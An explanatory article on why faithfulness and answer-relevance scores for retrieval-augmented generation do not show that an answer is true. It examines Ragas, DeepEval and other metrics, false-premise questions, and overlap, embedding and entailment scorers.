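# Why agreement with a prompt or source does not show that a generated answer is true

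## What a faithfulness score measures and what it leaves out

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever finds passages in the collection that seem relevant. The system puts those passages into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a popular evaluation toolkit of the same name, gives two reasons for using retrieval: a model alone cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that their training text rarely mentions. RAG supplements the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it absorbed in training, with text it can read when it answers.

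The direct way to measure how often such a system's answers are right is to compare each one with a reference answer that a person has written and checked, but most questions from real users have no reference answer. The retrieved passages are always available, so evaluators often settle for comparing the answer with those. *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the tool maker Langfuse, promotes this check on the grounds that it needs no reference answers and so can run on any dataset and on live traffic.

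Faithfulness, also called groundedness or factual consistency, is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. The source is the text an evaluator checks the answer against, usually the retrieved passages. Correctness is whether the answer is true, and checking this requires evidence independent of the source. A faithfulness score is easy to compute because it doesn't require that evidence, but for the same reason it can be high when the answer is false.

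### How the score is computed

A claim is one statement in an answer that an evaluator can check on its own. Es and colleagues' method starts by having a language model split the answer into claims. The model then goes through the claims one at a time and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passages support each. The score is the average of those verdicts:

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Here |S| is the number of claims in the answer, and |V| is the number that the model marked as supported. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Some tools use a small trained classifier instead.

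The worked example on the *Faithfulness* page of Ragas' current documentation uses the question of where and when Einstein was born. The source describes a German-born physicist with a birth date of 14 March 1879, and the answer gives Germany and 20 March 1879. Ragas splits the answer into two claims. The source supports the country but not the date, so the score is 0.5. Every claim counts equally, so an answer with nine supported claims about a museum's café and ticket prices and one invented closing time would score 0.9, even if the visitor had asked only about the closing time.

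"Supported" is also a looser standard than the formula suggests. In another example on the same page, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place. The source describes the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" of January 15, 1967, but doesn't mention the Super Bowl. The answer still scores 1.0. That score is reasonable, but a judge could reach it from that passage only by already knowing that the two names refer to the same game.

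Es and colleagues tested their method on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages on recent events. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page in its prompt and one without, and human annotators picked the more faithful of the two. The Ragas score picked the same answer 95% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with the annotators 72% of the time when asked to rate each answer out of ten, and 54% when asked to choose between the answers directly. Splitting an answer into statements and checking each one therefore seems to help, though the comparison was easy because the events happened after ChatGPT's training and it had little information about them without the page. The annotators judged agreement with the page, so the 95% is a result about faithfulness. The experiment did not measure how often the score picked the truer answer.

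Other tools use similar names for scores they calculate differently. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark in which a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over three judge models. In *RAG Faithfulness*, the vendor LatticeFlow AI describes its own metric, which gives half credit for a claim that the passages partly support. A score of 90% can therefore mean that one claim in ten lacks support, or that nine responses in ten contain no unsupported claims.

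### Supported and true are separate properties

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false or unsupported output, defines faithfulness as support from the provided or retrieved text and factuality as consistency with world knowledge at a given time. The time matters because a passage that is accurate when written can be false a year later.

A museum that used to close at 7 p.m. now closes at 6 p.m., and a visitor asks a RAG system when it closes.

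| | True today | False today |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | The system retrieves the updated page, which lists 6 p.m., and answers "6 p.m." | The system retrieves the old page, which lists 7 p.m., and answers "7 p.m." |
| **Not supported by the source** | The system retrieves the old page, but the model answers "6 p.m." from parametric knowledge | The system retrieves the old page, and the model answers "8 p.m." |

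An accurate scorer gives 1 to both answers in the top row and 0 to both in the bottom row. When the source is the old page, the answer that sends the visitor to a locked door therefore scores 1, while the answer that gets them there in time scores 0. Checking the answers against the page more carefully would not help, because the scorer already did this correctly.

The cases in the bottom row have established names. Vectara, which makes a widely available faithfulness classifier, gives an example in *HHEM v2* of a model that is given the text "I had a burger for lunch" and adds that Apollo 11 put astronauts on the moon. Vectara calls the addition "factual but hallucinated". LatticeFlow AI also separates unsupported claims by accuracy, calling them "self-knowledge" when they are correct and "hallucination" when they are not.

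*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains and checked every claim against both the retrieved passages and a reference answer. The most faithful system, built on Llama 3 70B, had a faithfulness of 95.9%, but only 60.6% of its claims agreed with the reference answer. About 60% of its claims were supported and correct, 36% were supported but incorrect, 3.3% were unsupported and incorrect, and 0.8% were unsupported but correct.

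The 36% figure overstates falsehood, perhaps by a lot, because the study counts a claim as "incorrect" whenever it does not follow from the reference answer, even if the claim is true and the reference happens to leave it out. The ranking of the systems is still informative. The least faithful of the eight, GPT-4 with an older keyword-based retriever, scored 87.9% on faithfulness but came second on agreement with the reference answers, at 61.0%. The second most faithful, at 95.2%, came sixth on agreement, at 53.1%. Someone choosing between these two by faithfulness would have picked the one that agreed less with the reference answers. These are 2024 models and newer ones would score differently, but the two scores would still measure different things.

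The distinction between faithfulness and truth comes from research on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which people judged one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's journalists. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were faithful, and another 7.8% contained unsupported material that was nonetheless true. Only 23.1% of the journalists' sentences were faithful, because the journalists added things they knew that were not in the article. Treating faithfulness as truth would therefore mean ranking the journalists below the best system. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' sentences to be factual and did not check them.

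The best automatic scorer tested was an entailment model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness and at 0.26 with those of factuality.

Annotators in that study checked the truth only of summaries that had already failed on faithfulness, and every faithful summary counted as factual. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) spell out the assumption in a footnote to *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They take news articles to be correct, so a summary cannot be both faithful and false. This is reasonable for BBC reports but much less reasonable for documents that a retriever finds in a company's file store or on the open web. The faithfulness score moved from summarisation to RAG without anything to replace that assumption.

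### How the makers of these metrics define them

The people who build faithfulness metrics mostly define them narrowly, and some say so explicitly. Amazon Web Services offers a RAG evaluation service in Bedrock, its platform for running language models, and publishes the prompts it gives to its judge models. In the faithfulness prompt for one judge, published on the page *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, Amazon asks how much of the answer's information is in the passages or follows from them by common sense, and adds, "Ignore any other mistakes, such as missing information, untruthful answers, grammar issues etc". A judge that follows this prompt is supposed to pass the 7 p.m. answer.

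Bedrock has separate prompts for judging correctness. If there is a reference answer, the judge must rely on it alone, and a response that matches it counts as correct even if it "is not truthful". If there is no reference answer, Amazon asks the judge whether the response is correct and accurate, but shows it the retrieved passages along with the question. A judge that doesn't know the museum's hours would then have only the old page to go by, so switching from the faithfulness evaluator to the correctness evaluator would add no new evidence.

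The definition of "faithfulness" can also vary within one product, so the same unsupported sentence could fail one check and pass another. AWS's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B Instruct* covers evaluations outside RAG, where a response is unfaithful only if it contradicts the context or the task implies that the answer must come from the context. Otherwise, the model may use its own knowledge, whether or not it can be verified.

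*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers what is probably the clearest definition. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, "According to the old page, the museum closes at 7 p.m." is true even if the page is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues say that they avoid judging factuality and that the quality of the source needs a separate measure. Jacovi and colleagues likewise require the model not to bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. The second version of their benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), updates the judge models but keeps the same prompts.

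Descriptions further from the research tend to be less cautious. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the standard formula for faithfulness and correctly defines it "with respect to the provided context". But the entry, which the OECD has not vetted, then associates higher values with "better factual alignment" and recommends the metric where accuracy is vital. It also discusses whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's output, a separate research topic also called faithfulness. Datadog, a monitoring company, refers to the retrieved passages as "ground truth context data" in its *Ragas Evaluations* documentation. LatticeFlow AI writes of "verified context", although the calculation does not check whether the context is true.

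### What must hold for a high score to show truth

If a claim follows from a passage, and the passage is true, then the claim is true. TruLens' *RAG Triad*, the documentation of another evaluation toolkit, includes this condition that the source be true. It states that an application that passes its checks is free of hallucination "up to the limit of its knowledge base", and that its answers are accurate provided the database contains only accurate information.

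A high faithfulness score shows that a system answered the question correctly only if the scorer's verdict is right, the source is true and current, and the claim answers the question instead of restating it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the museum's updated page correctly lists last admission at 5.30 p.m. and closing at 6 p.m., but the system, asked when the museum closes, answers 5.30 p.m. A scorer that only checks whether "5.30 p.m." appears on the page will wrongly pass this answer because it doesn't check what the time refers to.

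With the old page, the faithfulness score is correct and the answer is still false. A high score does not even indicate that the retriever found relevant passages, because an answer can be faithful to a page about the wrong museum. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares 113 configurations of RAG systems on the Ragas faithfulness score and a standard measure of how well the retriever ranks relevant passages near the top. The pooled correlation between the two was −0.01. The paper includes the caveat that pooling can hide patterns within a single benchmark, but a team that watches only faithfulness should not expect it to drop when retrieval gets worse.

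Even with a good scorer and a good source, an answer can be faithful without being useful. "The museum closes at the end of its opening hours" is true, and any page that lists the hours supports it, but a visitor learns nothing from it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports this reply, but the reply contains no reasons. A refusal can also be faithful without answering the question. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, scores correctness and faithfulness separately and notes that a response may be faithful but incorrect when it reports missing evidence and leaves an answerable question unanswered. To catch evasive replies, Jacovi and colleagues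 also have judge models decide whether a response sufficiently addresses the request. They count responses that fail this check as inaccurate, however well the document supports them.

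## Comparing the answer with the prompt: restated questions and false premises

Faithfulness scores compare an answer only with its source, so an evasive answer can score well. Evaluation toolkits therefore often add a score, called answer relevance in Ragas, that compares the answer with the question. This score is a reasonable check on whether the answer addresses the question, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true, because the question doesn't contain the correct answer.

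### How answer relevance works

Es and colleagues call an answer relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately. They state that the measure ignores factuality, and they designed it to penalise answers that are incomplete or contain redundant information. The calculation works backwards from the answer:

1. A language model receives the answer alone, with the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer", and writes *n* questions. Ragas now uses three by default.
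2. An embedding model turns the user's question and each generated question into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The scorer computes the cosine similarity between the user's question and each generated question, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and lower as they diverge.
4. The score is the average of these similarities.

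$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

Here *q* is the user's question and *qᵢ* is one of the generated questions.

The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* bases this on the idea that if an answer addresses the question correctly, it should be possible to reconstruct the question from the answer. For the question "Where is France and what is its capital?", the answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about where France is, so it scores lower than an answer that also mentions Paris.

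The model can reconstruct the question just as easily from a wrong answer. The same page reports a score of 0.917 for the response that the first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967. If the response gave 1977 instead, the model would most likely still write something like "When was the first Super Bowl?" The score would barely change because the generated questions leave out the date, which is what the user wanted to know.

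For the museum that closes at 6 p.m., and a visitor who asks "When does the museum close?", the likely results are:

| Answer | Question the model would probably write | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum closes at 6 p.m." | When does the museum close? | High |
| "The museum closes at 8 p.m." | When does the museum close? | High |
| "The museum closes at the end of its opening hours." | When does the museum close? | High |
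| "The museum has a café and a gift shop." | What facilities does the museum have? | Lower |
| "I don't know." | Any | 0 |

The zero in the last row comes from a rule that is not in Es and colleagues' formula. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the Ragas metric, the score is 0 if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time it writes a question. This helps catch evasions, but if the retrieved page doesn't list the museum's hours, "I don't know" scores 0 even though it is the best available answer, while an invented "8 p.m." scores close to 1.

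Es and colleagues tested answer relevance on the same 50 questions about recent events that they used for faithfulness. For each question, they paired ChatGPT's normal answer with one it wrote when told to answer "in an incomplete manner", and human annotators picked the more relevant of the two. The metric agreed with the annotators 78% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with them 52% of the time when it rated the answers and 40% when it chose between them directly, while chance agreement would be 50%. The metric therefore detects incomplete answers fairly well, but the experiment did not compare true answers with false ones, so the 78% is not evidence that a high score indicates truth.

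### Sentences that follow from the question alone

The sentence "The museum closes at the end of its opening hours" would probably pass both a relevance check and a faithfulness check, even though it gives no closing time. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a paper on training models with faithfulness scores, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) find such sentences by running the support check again with the question in place of the passages. If the scorer still accepts a sentence, they call it vacuous because it needed no evidence. Their example is "The song was released." in an answer to a question about a song.

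Let *g(s, x)* be the scorer's probability that the text *x* supports the sentence *s*. With passages *P*, question *q* and the threshold of 0.5 that Pham and colleagues use:

$$\text{supported: } g(s, P) \geq 0.5 \qquad \text{vacuous: } g(s, q) \geq 0.5$$

A supported sentence is vacuous if it would have passed as supported without any passages. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the vacuous share before any further training was 27.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, 26.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. These are shares only of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself, meaning those with less than half of their words in verbatim matches with the passages.

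Vacuous sentences raise the score of an answer with an invented closing time, just as supported claims about the café do. The invented time alone scores 0, but adding three supported but vacuous sentences, such as "The museum closes at a set time each day", raises the score to 0.75. Removing vacuous sentences from both the numerator and the denominator would bring it back to 0. If no sentences remain, the response is a non-answer and needs to be handled separately.

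The test requires one extra scorer call per sentence, and it could wrongly flag answers to yes-or-no questions. "The museum is open on Mondays" is a complete and informative reply to "Is the museum open on Mondays?", but a scorer that treats the question as a statement might accept the reply based on the question alone and mark it as vacuous.

A sentence that only restates the question can also be false. A question about when a song came out implies that it did come out. If the artist never released it, a scorer could still accept "The song was released" based on the question.

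### Questions with a false premise

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum's planetarium opened, but the museum has no planetarium. The reply "The planetarium opened in 1998" accepts the premise, and a question generated from that reply would match the visitor's question. A question generated from the correct reply, "The museum has no planetarium", would be different, perhaps "Does the museum have a planetarium?" The false reply is therefore likely to get a higher answer relevance score.

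Questions with false premises are fairly common. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13% of them. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. They also cite rates of 21% and 25% in two earlier collections of naturally occurring questions, and they expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less.

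Models often accept false premises in prompts. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge that already had truth labels, and wrote five prompts for each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. Averaged over the five prompts, models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, depending on the model. With the most demanding wording, they failed to challenge 37–70%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The tests date from December 2025 and include Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, so current models may do better.

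Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning text included doubts about the claim. A scorer that is given only the final answer can't use those doubts, and the final answers were, if anything, more decisive with reasoning switched on.

Sathyanathan and colleagues scored the responses with an LLM judge that agreed well with human annotators. On 397 responses, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. The judge's task was relatively easy, though, because it only had to decide whether the response agreed with a given claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The dataset already specified whether the claim was true.

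Other tests give the judge the correct information. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a judge prompt that states the false premise and the correct information alongside the question and the response. *SPINE* (2026), which tests whether models give in to sustained pressure from a user, has Claude Sonnet 5 compare each reply with the false premise and a reference correction, for 100 questions from a dataset built for this purpose. These designs are sound for studying models, but they require someone to have already established the truth, which nobody has done for the questions in live traffic.

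Wang and colleagues tested how well automatic checkers do without that help. They gave each checker a premise and varying amounts of evidence, then asked whether the premise was true. The premises came from questions about cancer and from synthetic questions built from the Wikidata database. One checker was MiniCheck, a small classifier trained to check claims against documents.

| Checker and evidence | False cancer premises rejected | True cancer premises accepted | False Wikidata premises rejected | True Wikidata premises accepted |
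|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, four retrieved passages | 99% | about 10% | 97% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |

On the cancer questions, MiniCheck rejected nearly everything, so its average accuracy across true and false premises is about 55%, barely better than guessing. The columns for false premises look excellent on their own, and a benchmark with only false-premise questions would show only those columns.

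The same trade-off appeared in complete answers. When models simply answered the question, they rarely rejected a false premise. Methods that made them look for false premises caught more, but also led them to "correct" users who were right. When Wang and colleagues gave questions with false premises a weight of 13% and the rest 87%, simply answering had the best expected score. Anyone who adds a premise check to a system or a scorer should therefore also measure how often it rejects true premises.

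Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to checkers that reject whatever they cannot verify. Such a checker will reject a true premise if it is missing from the four passages the retriever returned.

### When the source doesn't mention a claim

Some faithfulness scorers accept claims that the source doesn't mention. Ragas requires each claim to follow from the passages, but DeepEval, another widely used toolkit, counts a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts presented in the retrieval_context", according to its *Faithfulness* documentation. A setting named `penalize_ambiguous_claims` makes the metric stricter, but it is off by default. The FAQ on the same page says the metric only rewards supported claims, which doesn't match the default behaviour.

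There are compromises between these two rules. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, describes tools that let the judge reply "unsure" and then either leave those claims out of the calculation or give them half credit. Take an answer with four claims, of which the source supports one and doesn't mention the other three:

| Treatment of unmentioned claims | Calculation | Score |
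|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (Ragas) | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Give them half credit | (1 + 1.5)/4 | 0.63 |
| Leave them out | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| Count them as passes (DeepEval by default) | 4/4 | 1.00 |

All of these can appear on a dashboard under the name "faithfulness". *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a practitioner's blog post by eyanpen, describes a RAG system that gave a detailed answer about how mobile networks set up data sessions, although the retriever had returned only tables of contents. The judge marked all 20 claims as unclear, meaning it could not assess them, and the answer scored 1.00. The stricter setting would have given 0.00, but it can also penalize reasonable answers, because the judge marked a reasonable summary of detailed passages as unclear too.

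DeepEval has since added a mode in which another model, Jev, judges the whole answer. According to DeepEval's documentation, Jev answers separate questions about support and contradiction, with three quarters of the weight on support. If Jev judged correctly, the mobile-network answer would score about 0.25 in this mode.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) ran what amounts to a direct test of the default rule. They compared five retrieval methods and a condition with no passages on 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also served as the DeepEval judge.

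| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system without any source had the highest faithfulness score, 0.978. Bal and Puhan call this an artefact of the metric's definition, because without passages there is nothing to contradict. Under that definition the score should be 1, so the 0.022 shortfall is presumably judge error.

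Refusals could partly explain this result. The system prompt instructed the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents didn't contain enough information, so with no documents it should always have given that reply. Bal and Puhan do not report how often it did. They describe the answers in this condition as generic biomedical text that missed the specific question, which suggests that at least some were not refusals.

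A small experiment with other models shows how much such an instruction can reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to use only the material and to say when it did not cover something cut these rates to 0% and 6%. It is therefore plausible that GPT-4o-mini refused often in Bal and Puhan's test, but the high faithfulness score doesn't depend on refusals. With no passages to contradict, a refusal and a confident invention would both pass DeepEval's default rule.

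Ragas would treat the refusals differently. Mohammadi ran its faithfulness metric on 20 responses he had labelled by hand and found that it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, along with advice and simple arithmetic on figures in the material. All 20 responses scored below 1, including the five he had judged free of unsupported claims. Treating any score below 1 as a failure would fail every response and match his labels on only 15 of the 20. A team that switches from one toolkit to the other could therefore see its most cautious system move from the top of the ranking to the bottom without any change in the answers.

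The drop in answer relevancy from around 0.7 to 0.287 in Bal and Puhan's results is useful because it reflects responses that failed to address the question. DeepEval computes this score with an LLM judge instead of Ragas' generated questions, but for the same purpose. Bal and Puhan also conclude that the model's parametric knowledge is not enough to answer such questions reliably. Their experiment can't show that, because the prompt told the model to use only the documents. A low score might mean that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, or that it had the knowledge but followed the instruction not to use it.

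The no-passage condition is easy to repeat, and Bal and Puhan's whole study cost about $11 in API fees. If a scorer requires positive support, factual answers written without any passages should score close to 0. A score near 1 means the scorer is counting the absence of contradiction as support.

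## How scorers compute agreement, and where repeated wording raises the score

A scorer that requires positive support still needs a way to determine whether a passage supports a claim. The simplest methods count the words the two texts share, others compare vectors representing the texts, and many current ones use a model trained or prompted to judge whether one text follows from the other. Supported claims usually reuse some of the source's wording, so shared wording is a useful clue. But an unsupported claim can reuse the same words, and some methods are more likely than others to score it as supported when it does.

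### Word overlap

Overlap metrics count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) describes the two best-known metrics. ROUGE, the usual metric in summarisation, is the share of a reference text's n-grams that appear in the generated text. BLEU is the share of the generated text's n-grams that appear in the reference. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

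The reference is normally a human-written text. To check faithfulness instead, an evaluator can use the source as the reference and calculate how much of the answer appears in it.

Suppose a museum's page says "The museum closed at 5 p.m. until 2023 and now closes at 7 p.m." Three possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Supported? | Words found in the passage | Word pairs found | Longest match in order |
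|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum now closes at 7 p.m." | Yes | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| "The museum now closes at 5 p.m." | No | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| "Visitors must leave by seven in the evening" | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 8 |

Matching single words or word pairs can't separate 7 p.m. from 5 p.m. because the passage contains both times. The longest match separates them slightly, giving the true answer 1.0 and the false one 0.86. The paraphrase scores only 0.13 because the one word it shares with the passage is "the". Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the false answer.

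Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, call this kind of error intrinsic, because it recombines the source's own information in a way that contradicts the source. In one of their examples, the source says that a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year, and the summary says the same of a vaccine for Ebola, which the source also mentions. An extrinsic error adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Word overlap is more likely to catch extrinsic errors, because additions often use new words.

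Overlap does give some evidence of support. *FEQA* (2020), a study of summarisation, found that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences shared less text with the article. This link makes a high score harder to interpret, even from a more sophisticated scorer. *Faithful or Extractive* (2021) compared summarisation systems by copy share, the fraction of an output's words that lie in verbatim matches with the source. Systems with a higher copy share tended to score higher on every faithfulness metric in the comparison. From the scores alone, it was unclear whether those systems were better at writing faithful summaries or only copied more.

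Copying whole sentences can also mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines summaries made only of copied sentences, and its categories of problems include incorrect references, incomplete references and misleading selections. If a page says "The café is on the ground floor. It closes at 4 p.m.", an answer about the museum that copies only the second sentence has a copy share of 100% but presents the café's closing time as the museum's.

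Overlap can also distort the evaluation of other scorers. Researchers who build hallucination detectors sometimes use ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong, then measure how well a detector finds them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that this overstates the detectors' performance in question answering. All the detectors did much worse when an LLM judge validated against human judgements decided which answers were wrong. Simple signals such as answer length could match some complex detectors.

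### Embedding similarity

An embedding model can recognise that "seven in the evening" and "7 p.m." are close in meaning. A typical scorer of this kind calculates the cosine similarity between the answer *r* and each retrieved passage *d*, and keeps the highest value:

$$E(r) = \max_{d} \; \cos(\phi(r), \phi(d))$$

Here φ is the embedding model. BERTScore, as Scialom and colleagues describe it, matches each word of the generated text to the most similar word in the reference and averages these similarities. Each word's vector depends on its context, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences.

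These methods reduce the penalty for paraphrasing, but they still measure resemblance. "The museum now closes at 5 p.m." and "The museum now closes at 7 p.m." differ in only one of their seven words, so their vectors will probably be very close. The closing time matters to a visitor, but it is a small part of what the vectors represent.

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared the output of four language models with reference summaries. The cosine similarity of their embeddings was between 99.1% and 99.5% for all four models, while single-word BLEU scores ranged from 0.57% to 7.58%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models paraphrase well. It could equally mean that the embedding score is close to its maximum for almost any text on the same subject, in which case it would be a poor test of the details. The paper also notes that two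 texts can be similar by this measure without one following from the other.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is better suited to checking faithfulness than a similarity score. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The evaluator uses the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis.

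Early attempts did poorly because these models had learned mainly from pairs of single sentences, and evaluators gave them whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, show a model giving a probability of 0.91 that a document entails a three-sentence summary, although the document does not support the third sentence. Their solution is to compare the texts sentence by sentence:

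1. Split the source into *M* sentences and the answer into *N* sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair, which gives a probability *E<sub>ij</sub>* that source sentence *i* entails answer sentence *j*.
3. For each answer sentence, keep the highest probability.
4. Average these values over the answer.

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

For the same summary, the probabilities were:

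| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The bottom row averages 0.67. The 0.04 shows which sentence has the problem, and without that sentence the summary would score 0.985.

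When a scorer takes the highest value, adding text to the source can raise an answer sentence's score but never lower it, so one source sentence that the model wrongly scores high is enough to pass an unsupported claim. Laban and colleagues recognise that this version is sensitive to extreme values. They also built a version that sorts all the probabilities for an answer sentence into a histogram and uses a small trained layer to convert the histogram into a score.

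Comparing a claim with one source sentence at a time also causes false rejections. If a page says "The museum closes at 7 p.m. On Sundays it closes an hour earlier", neither sentence alone supports "The museum closes at 6 p.m. on Sundays". Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, estimate that 18–48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine material from more than one source sentence. Their method, InFusE, ranks the source sentences by how closely they relate to the claim and adds them to the premise one at a time. It stops when the probability of "neutral" no longer falls, which keeps the premise short, and uses the entailment probability at that point as the score. When Zhang and colleagues used whole documents as the premise instead, most faithful sentences scored close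 to zero.

### The overlap heuristic

Choosing the right sentences doesn't help if the entailment model relies on shared words to compare them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had learned to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, which they call the lexical overlap heuristic. For example, "The museum now closes at 5 p.m." is made up of words from the museum's passage.

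This is hard to test because the heuristic usually gives the right answer. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right either by understanding the sentence or by matching words. McCoy and colleagues therefore generated 30,000 pairs from templates, half of which the heuristic gets wrong, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". They also tested two narrower versions, one that accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise and one that accepts any complete clause or phrase from it.

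They trained four models on a large entailment dataset called MNLI and then tested them. One was BERT, then among the best models available. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On the new pairs, the models were almost always right when the heuristic gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object. It scored 49% on clauses that followed "if", so about half the time it would accept that "the museum closes at 5 p.m." follows from "If it snows, the museum closes at 5 p.m."

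The training data are a likely cause of these failures. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in MNLI that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about words like "not". The failures became less severe when examples similar to the test pairs were added to the training data, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the data.

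Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in actual summaries. InFusE gave some unfaithful summary sentences scores close to 1, even though its entailment model had been trained on MNLI and on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with one sentence that supports it and another that doesn't. In a sample they checked by hand, most of these unfaithful sentences overlapped heavily with the source and differed from it only in a few words or in word order. They give no count, so this is evidence that the error occurs in practice, but not of how often.

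### Question-answering checks

Question-answering checks look for specific facts in the source instead of comparing whole sentences. Scialom and colleagues' QuestEval is one of the best-known examples. For the part of the score that concerns faithfulness, it works as follows:

1. Select the names and nouns in the generated text as candidate answers.
2. Have a model write a question for each candidate.
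3. Discard any question that a question-answering model can't answer correctly from the generated text itself.
4. Have the same model answer the remaining questions from the source.
5. Compare each pair of answers and average the results.

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,r) \in Q} F_1\big(A(D,q),\, r\big)$$

*Q* is the set of question–answer pairs, and *A(D, q)* is the model's answer to question *q* from the source *D*. F1 here measures word overlap between this answer and the one in the pair, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for no words in common. The full QuestEval score combines this with a recall measure, which uses questions written from the source to check whether the summary leaves out important information.

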